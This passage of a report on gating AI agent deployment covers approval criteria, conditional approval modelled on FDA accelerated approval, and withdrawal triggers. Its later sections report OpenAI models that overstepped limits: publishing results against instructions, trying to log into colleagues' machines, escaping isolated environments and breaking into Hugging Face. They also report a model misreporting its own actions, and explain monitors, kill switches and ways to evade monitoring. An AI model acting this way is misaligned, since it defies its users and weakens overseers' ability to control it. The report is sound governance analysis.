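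The auditor who certifies the evidence shouldn't vote on the approval, because she would later have to audit the results of her own decision. A company with six employees can't separate all these roles, but two founders can check the evidence for each other's agents.

A sponsor's early attestation can determine, without anyone noticing, whether an agent needs legal approval later. In *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates*, the business owner attests at the first gate whether an agent deals with customers. At the fourth gate, a high-risk agent needs the legal department's approval only if it deals with customers. A business owner in a hurry therefore has a reason to decide that an agent that drafts replies for staff to send doesn't deal with customers.

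### Combining the results

Suppose a company scores each agent out of 100 in four areas, weights the scores by importance, and approves any agent that averages at least 80.

| Area | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 95 | 40% | 38 |
| Evaluation | 90 | 25% | 22.5 |
| Permissions | 85 | 20% | 17 |
| Logging | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Total | | 100% | 80.5 |

This agent passes with a nearly useless log. An agent with perfect scores in the other three areas would score 85 with no log at all, and one with no permission controls could still score 80. With a pass mark of 80, an area can block approval by itself only if its weight is above 20%. Giving each area a weight of 25% wouldn't fix this, because an agent with a logging score of 20 could still pass if everything else were perfect.

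Whoever sets the weights also has a lot of influence over a close result. Moving five percentage points of weight from performance to logging would lower this agent's total to 76.75, and moving them the other way would raise it to 84.25.

If the company takes the lowest score instead, the agent gets 20 and fails. Eric Breck and colleagues at Google proposed this rule for machine learning systems in *The ML Test Score* (2017), which lists 28 tests in four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals, so an excellent model with no monitoring scores zero.

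Points still add up within an area, so a team that has never tried to restore an earlier version of its model can compensate with other infrastructure tests. Taking the lowest score also makes sense only if the scales are comparable. A result of 97% is a failure for the refund agent's log, and a stop drill doesn't produce a percentage.

Must-meet criteria avoid this problem because each has its own threshold in its own units. Scored criteria are still useful for agents that have met every must-meet criterion, for example to decide which of three to launch first. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* mixes the two approaches, requiring a pass rate of at least 95% across all test cases and no open defects rated critical or high. An agent could fail seven of 150 tests, all of them about the log, and still meet the required pass rate. The defect rule would stop the agent only if someone had rated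 the missing log as critical or high.

A long list of must-meet criteria will stop some good agents by chance. If a good agent has a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests, it has only a 54% chance of passing all 12. Gatekeepers should therefore keep the list short and decide beforehand when a team may retest.

### Conditional approval of drugs

Reviewers who don't want to refuse an agent often approve it on condition that the team later supplies whatever is missing. American drug regulators have used conditional approval for more than 30 years, and their records show how often the promised evidence arrives late.

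Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases. The manufacturer only has to show an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, it must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Manufacturers usually run these trials while already selling the drug.

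*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 study by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, one of them by nearly twelve. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials were late.

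The figure of 35 out of 104 understates how common delays are, because the 104 include trials that were not yet due. The medical news site HCPLive reports that, in a study of 100 trials that manufacturers had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late.

The FDA reasonably replies that only 6% of products approved this way at least a decade ago are still on sale without confirmation, according to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. Some of these are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which has too few patients for a trial. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an advocacy group's analysis of 344 approvals up to 2024, found that 189 had become full approvals and 45 had ended in withdrawal. Most of the rest were less than five years old. Manufacturers do settle whether the drug works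 in most cases, but patients may spend years taking an ineffective drug in the meantime.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval. The FDA can still make exceptions, because under the law it "may require, as appropriate" such a trial (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval*, 2025). In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency said it generally intended to use this power. A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has begun to enrol patients (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). The law also requires progress reports every 180 days instead of every year, and allows faster withdrawals.

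Starting early seems to help. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that later became full approvals. The median time to full approval was 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it wasn't. The early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the study found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. But it could still help, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. Similarly, a team whose agent already pays refunds by itself has less reason to finish the log.

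The record since 2022 is mixed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking manufacturers to withdraw them. Manufacturers have contested only three proposed withdrawals: two under the old rules, which took 11 and 30 months, and one under the new rules, which took seven. But Exondys 51, which the FDA approved in 2016 for a muscle-wasting disease, is still on sale even though its manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming that it works. Pharmacy Times (2025) reports that in January 2025 the inspector general still described the confirmatory trial as a guardrail that was "limited in execution".

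The FDA has also approved a drug, Forzinity, before its confirmatory trial had begun to enrol patients. Forzinity treats a genetic disorder that fewer than 150 living Americans have. Its manufacturer had planned to fund the trial by selling a voucher, received on approval, for faster review of another drug. A team does something similar when it offers to pay for an agent's log out of the money the agent saves on clerks. The organisation would then have to accept the risk of running the agent without a log until the savings could pay for one.

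Failing the trial doesn't always have consequences either. Elevidys, a gene therapy also made by Sarepta, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA still gave it full approval for some patients. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency bypassed its usual withdrawal procedure and abruptly demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments. It then partly reversed that decision.

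The case for conditional approval is stronger for drugs than for agents. The FDA created accelerated approval because people with AIDS were waiting too long for new treatments, and patients with such diseases may have no good alternative. If the retailer doesn't let its agent issue refunds on its own, customers can still get their money through a clerk. A confirmatory trial also takes years, while a team can often repair a log in weeks.

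### Rules for exceptions

Exceptions should be rare, but a company that forbids them will probably get unrecorded ones. The gatekeepers should decide in advance which criteria allow exceptions. Must-meet criteria allow none, because a must-meet criterion that the gatekeepers could waive would in effect be a scored one.

Suppose the refund agent is eventually approved and has been paying refunds alone for six months when its recovery drill result expires. The retailer had marked this criterion as open to exceptions. The engineer who runs the drill is ill, and nobody can repeat it for three weeks. The agent has met the criterion before and nothing important has changed, so the gatekeepers could reasonably grant an exception on these terms.

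| Term | For the expired drill | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of payments engineering, who has reserved two days for the drill | Everyone assumes that someone else is arranging it |
| Work under way | A replacement engineer has already started preparing the test | The team has promised to do something but has no means of doing it |
| Compensating control | The payment service holds each refund for two hours and pays at most 300 a day | The possible loss stays the same while the safeguard is missing |
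| Expiry | 21 days | The exception lasts until someone remembers it |
| Automatic return | From day 22, the payment service refuses any refund without a clerk's approval | Withdrawal requires another meeting, and perhaps an argument |

The compensating control has to do part of what the missing mechanism would have done. The two-hour hold would do that, but a promise to discuss the drill every Monday would not. The drug system has a similar gap. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a safety board monitors patients in a confirmatory trial and can stop the trial early, but patients who take the same drug outside the trial have no such protection.

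Automatic return is probably the most important of these terms, because it changes who has to act. To withdraw a drug against its manufacturer's wishes, the FDA has to make a case and defend it, possibly for months. But if the retailer sets the end date in the payment service on the day it grants the exception, the agent loses its authority on that date unless the team brings new evidence. *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* gives "Complete bias testing within 7 days" as an example condition and tracks it as a task with a deadline. It doesn't specify what happens to the agent if the team misses the deadline, so the agent would probably keep running with the task overdue.

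A condition that the team must meet before launch is much safer. The same templates give the example of updating the support instructions before an agent goes live. If someone outside the team confirms the update before turning the agent on, no customer is exposed to the gap.

Someone more senior should decide on any extension, and the gatekeepers should allow only one. NASA's manager waived the shuttle's launch constraint for six flights in a row. The gatekeepers should also look at all open exceptions together, since two small ones can be dangerous in combination. If the recovery drill has expired and the clerks are two weeks behind with their audit, the retailer might find a fault late and then be unable to undo the damage.

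### The decision on the refund agent

The refund agent has met every criterion except logging. The auditor could reconstruct only 290 of 299 refunds, because one payment tool doesn't record the agent's identity.

The head of customer service has a good argument for approving the agent anyway. About 30 refunds a day go through the faulty tool. If the agent makes one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, those refunds will include about one wrong payment a month, worth at most $50. Each day of delay takes 42 hours of clerks' time, so a two-week hold would take nearly 600 hours. She offers to have the tool repaired within 30 days of the launch.

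Her arithmetic is correct, but she has applied the agent's error rate to a risk that doesn't depend on it. The evaluation measured how often the agent misjudges a request, so it can't be used to estimate how often an employee or another program might send money through a tool that doesn't record who used it. At the tool's present volume, such misuse could cost up to $1,500 a day, and nobody could tell from the log who was responsible. The missing record would also weaken the later audits, because anyone who found a wrong refund and searched the log for similar ones couldn't tell which of this tool's refunds the agent had paid.

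By offering to repair the tool later, she is asking for conditional approval without a compensating control. The obvious control would be to block the tool, and then the agent wouldn't need an exception for it.

It would be better to block the tool and have the auditor draw a new sample of 299 than to approve the agent immediately for refunds that go through the other tools. All 290 of those refunds in the original sample were traceable, but that gives only 94.6% confidence that the log meets the 99% standard, just short of the required 95%. With immediate approval, the team would also be choosing the group to count after seeing where the failures were.

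The decision is therefore a hold, one of the four outcomes in Cooper's method. Clerks keep approving refunds while the team repairs or blocks the tool, and then the auditor repeats the reconstruction test. A repair changes one of the agent's tools, so the test result for the $50 limit also expires, and a payments engineer has to repeat that test.

The gatekeepers can record the gap as Cuneo and colleagues propose, by listing the unmet requirement, the person responsible, the evidence that would close the gap and its effect on deployment. Their fictional bank similarly authorises further engineering and testing but not deployment, because its logging is only partially sufficient and several other controls are absent or untested.

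If nobody was ever going to misuse the tool, the hold will use nearly 600 hours of clerks' time to avoid very little. If the gatekeepers conclude that 99% was too strict, they can lower the standard before the next sample and write down why 30 untraceable refunds a day are acceptable. If they struggle to explain why, the original standard was probably about right.

### When to withdraw approval

An approval should specify which events will return the agent to a lower autonomy stage. At the limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, the refund agent makes an average of seven a week. If errors occur independently, the chance of 14 or more in a week is

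1 − Σ (e⁻⁷ × 7ᵏ / k!), summed from k = 0 to 13, ≈ 1.3%.

A trigger of 14 wrong payments a week therefore looks sensible, since an agent within its limit would rarely reach it.

But clerks audit only 11% of refunds, so they find about one in ten wrong payments, or 0.7 a week for an agent at its limit. For them to find an average of 14 a week, the agent would have to make about 140. That is an error rate of 2%, twenty times the limit. The trigger has to count the errors that clerks find, so it must be much lower.

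| Wrong payments per 1,000 requests | Average made per week | Average found per week | Chance of finding 3 or more in a week | Chance of finding 4 or more in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.7 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 14 | 1.4 | 16% | 5% |
| 5 | 35 | 3.5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 70 | 6.9 | 97% | 91% |

With a trigger of three, an agent at its limit would lose its approval by chance nearly twice a year. With a trigger of four, this would happen about once every three years, but the retailer would be slower to notice a real problem. Three seems better for the refund agent because a false alarm takes up only a few days of clerks' time. False alarms will be somewhat more common than the table shows, since errors tend to come in groups.

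Neither trigger detects a doubled error rate quickly. At two wrong payments per 1,000 requests, it would take about six weeks on average before clerks found three wrong payments in one week. The retailer can add a second trigger of 16 errors found in 13 weeks. An agent at its error limit would reach 16 in only about 2% of 13-week periods, and an agent with twice that error rate would do so in about 71%.

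The approval should end the first time certain events happen, such as a refund to someone other than the original payer, a payment missing from the log, or a failed stop drill. Software can act on some of these events immediately. For instance, if a test result expires and no exception has been granted, the payment service can start requiring a clerk's approval again.

AWS recommends automatically rolling back an agent when its quality falls below a threshold after launch, and testing the rollback every quarter. But a rollback doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's authority. If the retailer restores last month's version, that version can still pay refunds on its own. Restoring it also won't help if the errors come from a new kind of fraud that the older version misses too. To withdraw the agent's authority, the retailer has to change what the payment service accepts from it.

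The person on duty should be able to reduce the agent's authority without asking anyone, but only the gatekeepers should be able to restore it. Cuneo and colleagues similarly let an organisation narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but require a new decision for any expansion. They add that an absence of incidents is informative only if the organisation could have detected them. A week without incidents after a withdrawal is weak evidence that the agent has improved, because clerks are approving every refund again. The gatekeepers need to know what caused the errors. If the log shows three unrelated mistakes and nothing has changed since the last evaluation, they can reasonably attribute the alarm to chance and restore the approval within a day or two.

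### Delay and unapproved agents

Gates delay useful agents as well as bad ones. In *Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates*, a high-risk agent passes through four gates, and the approvers' deadlines total 18 to 23 working days. For a medium-risk agent, the total is up to ten days. These totals assume that the agent passes every gate the first time. The final gate for a high-risk agent can take ten working days, and a delay that long for the refund agent would take up about another 600 hours of clerks' time.

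People may also avoid a slow review. AWS warns that teams bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and Gartner expects excessive controls to tempt staff into building agents in secret. An agent that nobody has reviewed may have no log, no owner and no off-switch, so a very strict gate could leave a company with worse controls overall. This risk is plausible, but AWS gives no figures for how often teams bypass approval, and it sells tools that automate approvals.

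The usual reply is that requirements should increase with risk. AWS describes three tiers. Minor changes to an agent's instructions need only automated tests, integrating a new tool also needs a colleague's review, and giving the agent more autonomy also needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner. The refund team's request would belong in the top tier.

The tiers are sensible, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. AWS puts adjustments to logging settings in the lowest tier, where no person has to approve them. For the refund agent, such an adjustment could remove the field an auditor needs to trace a payment. The retailer could instead compare the old and new versions' results, and send a change to a higher tier if it affects more than a few decisions or any field in the log.

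AWS also suggests that low-risk changes can go ahead automatically if the approver doesn't respond in time, while higher-risk ones go to a backup approver. Automatic approval may be fine for a spelling correction, but it should never apply to an increase in an agent's authority, because the agent could then start paying refunds on its own while the head of finance was on holiday.

Many experiments need no gate. The World Economic Forum recommends formal review when an agent begins to interact with company systems, work across teams or take actions with serious consequences. An employee who builds an agent to summarise meeting notes could use it without a review, as long as it stays on her computer and can't send anything. If the payment service refuses requests from any agent that isn't on the company's register, a team that skips the review can't use its agent to pay refunds.

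Teams can avoid much of the delay by testing the infrastructure early. The refund team didn't test its log until the end. If it had tried to reconstruct one refund from each payment tool in the first week, it would have found the faulty tool within an hour or two and could have repaired it long before the review.

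## How AI developers have applied conditions to their own agents

The companies that build the most capable AI models also use their own agents, mainly for research and programming. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of this work several times because its controls had not kept up with its models, and each time it had to decide what would justify resuming. Those decisions resemble the gatekeepers' hold on the refund agent. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from OpenAI.

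| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | For how long | What it did before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' access to a long-running model | Unpublished | Built new monitoring and tried it on past failures |
| Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems better and extended its monitoring |
| Individual research jobs | Until each met a new security standard | Moved them to more secure environments |
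| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had agents attack the research systems, repaired the flaws and cut off the internet |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Planned further training of the same base model |

### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods and had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. The model sometimes overstepped its limits, and once published results on a public website although its user had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI's evaluations had not covered this kind of behaviour, so the company paused access.

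OpenAI had lacked a way to judge a long series of actions. Many controls check an agent's actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can still lead to a result the user would have refused. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and built a monitor that reads the whole series and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI considered the ones they missed minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

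OpenAI did these things in a sensible order, but an outsider can't tell what result would have kept the model switched off. "Considerably more" could describe an improvement from 20% to 50% or one from 50% to 95%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or misses, or who rated the misses as minor.

The rating matters because two of the misses look minor mainly as a result of the model's actions failing. In one, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it could stop, but the command timed out. If severity depends on the outcome, a dangerous attempt is rated minor whenever something else happens to prevent the damage. NASA's reviewers were similarly reassured when shuttles came back with eroded O-rings.

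A criterion for the monitor could have settled these points in advance. The numbers here are illustrative.

An engineer who did not help build the monitor assembles 59 different cases, unseen by the monitor's developers, in which the model attempts a serious unwanted action. An action is serious if it would cause serious harm if it succeeded, under a definition that the heads of research and safety signed before the test. The monitor fails if it lets any of these actions take effect or pauses more than an agreed share of ordinary sessions. The evidence is the full record of each session and the monitor's decisions. The result expires when the model or the monitor changes.

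A monitor that missed 5% of serious actions would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 out of 59 in a test. The model must actually misbehave in each test case. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, and a replay without misbehaviour is no evidence that the monitor works.

OpenAI may have had fewer than 59 different serious incidents. If it had twelve and the monitor caught them all, that would support a catch rate of only about 78%. OpenAI could add planted cases or keep access narrow enough to tolerate the uncertainty, though narrow access needs its own conditions.

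Restored access lasts 30 days and covers only named employees and systems. If the monitor pauses a session over a serious action, a person on duty who has no stake in the task decides whether the session may resume. Each week, an analyst outside the team reads a random sample of sessions that the monitor did not flag. Access ends if anyone finds a serious action that the monitor missed. The evidence is the access list, the record of each pause and the analyst's notes.

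In OpenAI's design, the monitor alerts the user, who wants the work finished and can continue the session if the alarm seems false. The weekly sample is there because the finding of "no serious circumvention" may partly reflect what the monitor can detect. Even with perfect detection, 300 sessions without an incident would only rule out a rate above about 1%, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions. It has also kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, so the replay of the first version no longer tests the one in use.

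OpenAI defends restoring access this way by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company has to learn from limited use and be ready to withdraw access. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, considers this approach reactive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he wants AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, where several layers of protection keep one failure from causing a disaster. OpenAI is right about the limits of testing, but learning from failures is only reasonable when the first failure is tolerable. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other people had already used them.

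### Research jobs that stay paused until they comply

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a separate problem in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

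OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level. Similarly, the refund gatekeepers treat a condition as unmet until it has been demonstrated, whereas the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

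Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a wider pause. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

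The same announcement set a security standard for research jobs, which OpenAI calls workloads. The standard covers isolating untrusted code, separating workloads from the internet, reducing permanent permissions and continuously simulating attacks. Some work with Astra already met it, but "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

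This is a must-meet criterion with a good default. A workload that doesn't comply stays off without anyone having to argue for keeping it off, and the researchers who want it back have a reason to fix its security quickly. OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as great, which makes it more likely that the rule had some real effect.

Outsiders still can't check how many workloads stopped, who certified the ones that resumed, or which tests they passed. But one requirement is specific enough to test. OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give unauthorised access to the internet. It later had agents attack the few services that still had outside connections, for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as finding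 flaws that gave limited internet access "in almost every one of these services". The controls had apparently not met the requirement.

### Thirty minutes and 20%

News reports on the August measures, such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), cited alerts within 30 minutes and a 20% increase in computing for monitoring. Both figures appear in OpenAI's announcement, with qualifications that change their meaning.

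The company "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are "expected to pause the activity" if they can't. Under this procedure, the activity could continue for about an hour after the system surfaces it. The target also doesn't limit how long the system may take to surface a concern.

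The 20% is an estimate of the extra computing that monitoring needs, relative to the work being monitored and not to everything OpenAI runs. If the monitored agents use 1,000 hours of computing, monitoring adds roughly 200, though the share varies a lot from job to job. In August, OpenAI required the monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

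Later results were more informative than the target. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This measure is stricter than the target because it counts time from the start of the misbehaviour. An unplanned case in September is better evidence, since the monitor's builders already knew about the Hugging Face incident. The system flagged the September case within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

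### Resuming without the internet

In that September case, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI made repairs.

After a test finds flaws and they are repaired, the system needs a new test, just as the refund auditor needs a new sample of 299. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its tests had revealed no way to get online that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. A gatekeeper would want to know how many escape attempts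 failed after the last repair and how much effort went into them.

OpenAI also reduced what could go wrong by cutting off internet access during training, even for models that will later browse the web. Restricting access is often better than accepting a gap in the controls, because the decision then depends less on the monitor. The restriction will last until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". As Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out, OpenAI did not explain what those improvements would be. It could write the condition now, before it knows how the next safeguards will perform.

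Some outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. A reviewer using the refund agent's review form would mark those repairs "not yet demonstrated".

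### Requiring a safety case

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should in future have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on its most capable models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

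A safety case supports only the context it was written for. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training. A convincing case for training a model without internet access would therefore not justify giving the model to employees who let it read their email. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

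According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a second team member to write a "dissent report" identifying weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, so the sponsor can't outvote the head of safety. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which wants the model built.

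Some of the guidelines are close to being criteria.

| Guideline, as reported | Can a training run fail it? | What OpenAI still has to set |
|---|---|---|
| The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Yes | The time limit, and what the person must do besides acknowledge the alert |
| Nobody can alter the records of what agents did | Yes | Who tries to alter them, and how often |
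| Monitoring catches a high share of unwanted actions | No | The share, and the cases used to measure it |
| The run stops if signs that the model recognises tests pass a threshold | Only once there is a threshold | The threshold and the measurement |
| The team pauses affected runs if a new flaw could invalidate the safety case | Yes, after the fact | Who decides that a flaw is serious enough |

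The automatic pause improves on the August procedure, which depended on people to stop a run. In November, OpenAI moved more of the decision into software with Control Room, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Control Room gives each research job an identifier and checks it whenever the job requests model output. Every job that involves agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If someone stops a job, it loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job is refused.

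If the software works as OpenAI describes, a researcher can't get round this requirement by promising to write the safety case later. But software can check only that an approved safety case exists. Reviewers have to judge whether its argument is sound, and OpenAI had written weeks earlier that it was still building towards real safety cases.

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. If an alert and its investigation each took the full 30 minutes allowed in August, the switch would account for about 1% of the delay, so a faster switch would barely shorten it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the underlying job may keep running after it loses access to the model. OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

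The dissent report depends on staff feeling free to write one. In October, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said the researchers had violated its rules on sensitive information and denied any link to safety concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders can't verify that explanation, but they could later check how many dissent reports changed or delayed a run.

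### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The new model did worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it behaves as people intend. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

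Such a model is a poor candidate for autonomy however capable it is, because it doesn't reliably stay within its authority. In Cooper's terms, OpenAI chose to recycle the project, since it hopes to train the same base model further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, praised the decision and noted that it left OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a strong position. Because the decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage, it is better evidence of a working gate than a policy document would be.

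Jain compares the model with its predecessor. This standard is practical because a company always has the previous version to test against and doesn't need to agree on a minimum score first. But a model that is slightly better than a bad predecessor would pass. And if each version may be two percentage points worse than the last, after five updates the model could be ten points worse than the original, even though every version passed. A fixed minimum would prevent this. The interview doesn't include the size of the decline, so an outsider can't tell whether a decline half as large would have led to the same decision.

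### Stage reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process very like stage-gating, with three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to the public. A safety review is required before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

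The review asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, "may" review the conclusions, and a board committee may oversee them. Changing "may" to "must" for the most capable models would add little work and would let outsiders ask afterwards whether the required review took place.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives them the access it considers necessary for each evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

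Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. One claim they will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", meaning that no model has covertly worked against its developer. A single counterexample would refute this, so it is a much better subject for a review than whether the protections are sufficient. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so the questions that Apollo lists as unanswered are worth a reader's attention.

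### What the written commitments allow

The companies based these decisions on policies they wrote themselves. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks associated with a model at the "High" capability level be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

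In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means in practice to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A policy that covers both biological weapons and cyber attacks can hardly set one number for every risk. But the people who decide whether a risk is small enough also answer for the company's revenue, so the details of each decision matter more than the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

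The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI promised to revise that policy to cover training and deployment together.

OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic went further when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked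 adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that early policies, including Anthropic's, had set conditions for halting development when safeguards fell short.

Anthropic's new policy relies on a published safety roadmap, risk reports every three to six months, and sign-off by senior leaders and the board before major advances. The company lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The reasoning seems to be that some safeguards are worth adopting only if rivals adopt them too, since a careful company that stops development may leave the lead to a less careful one.

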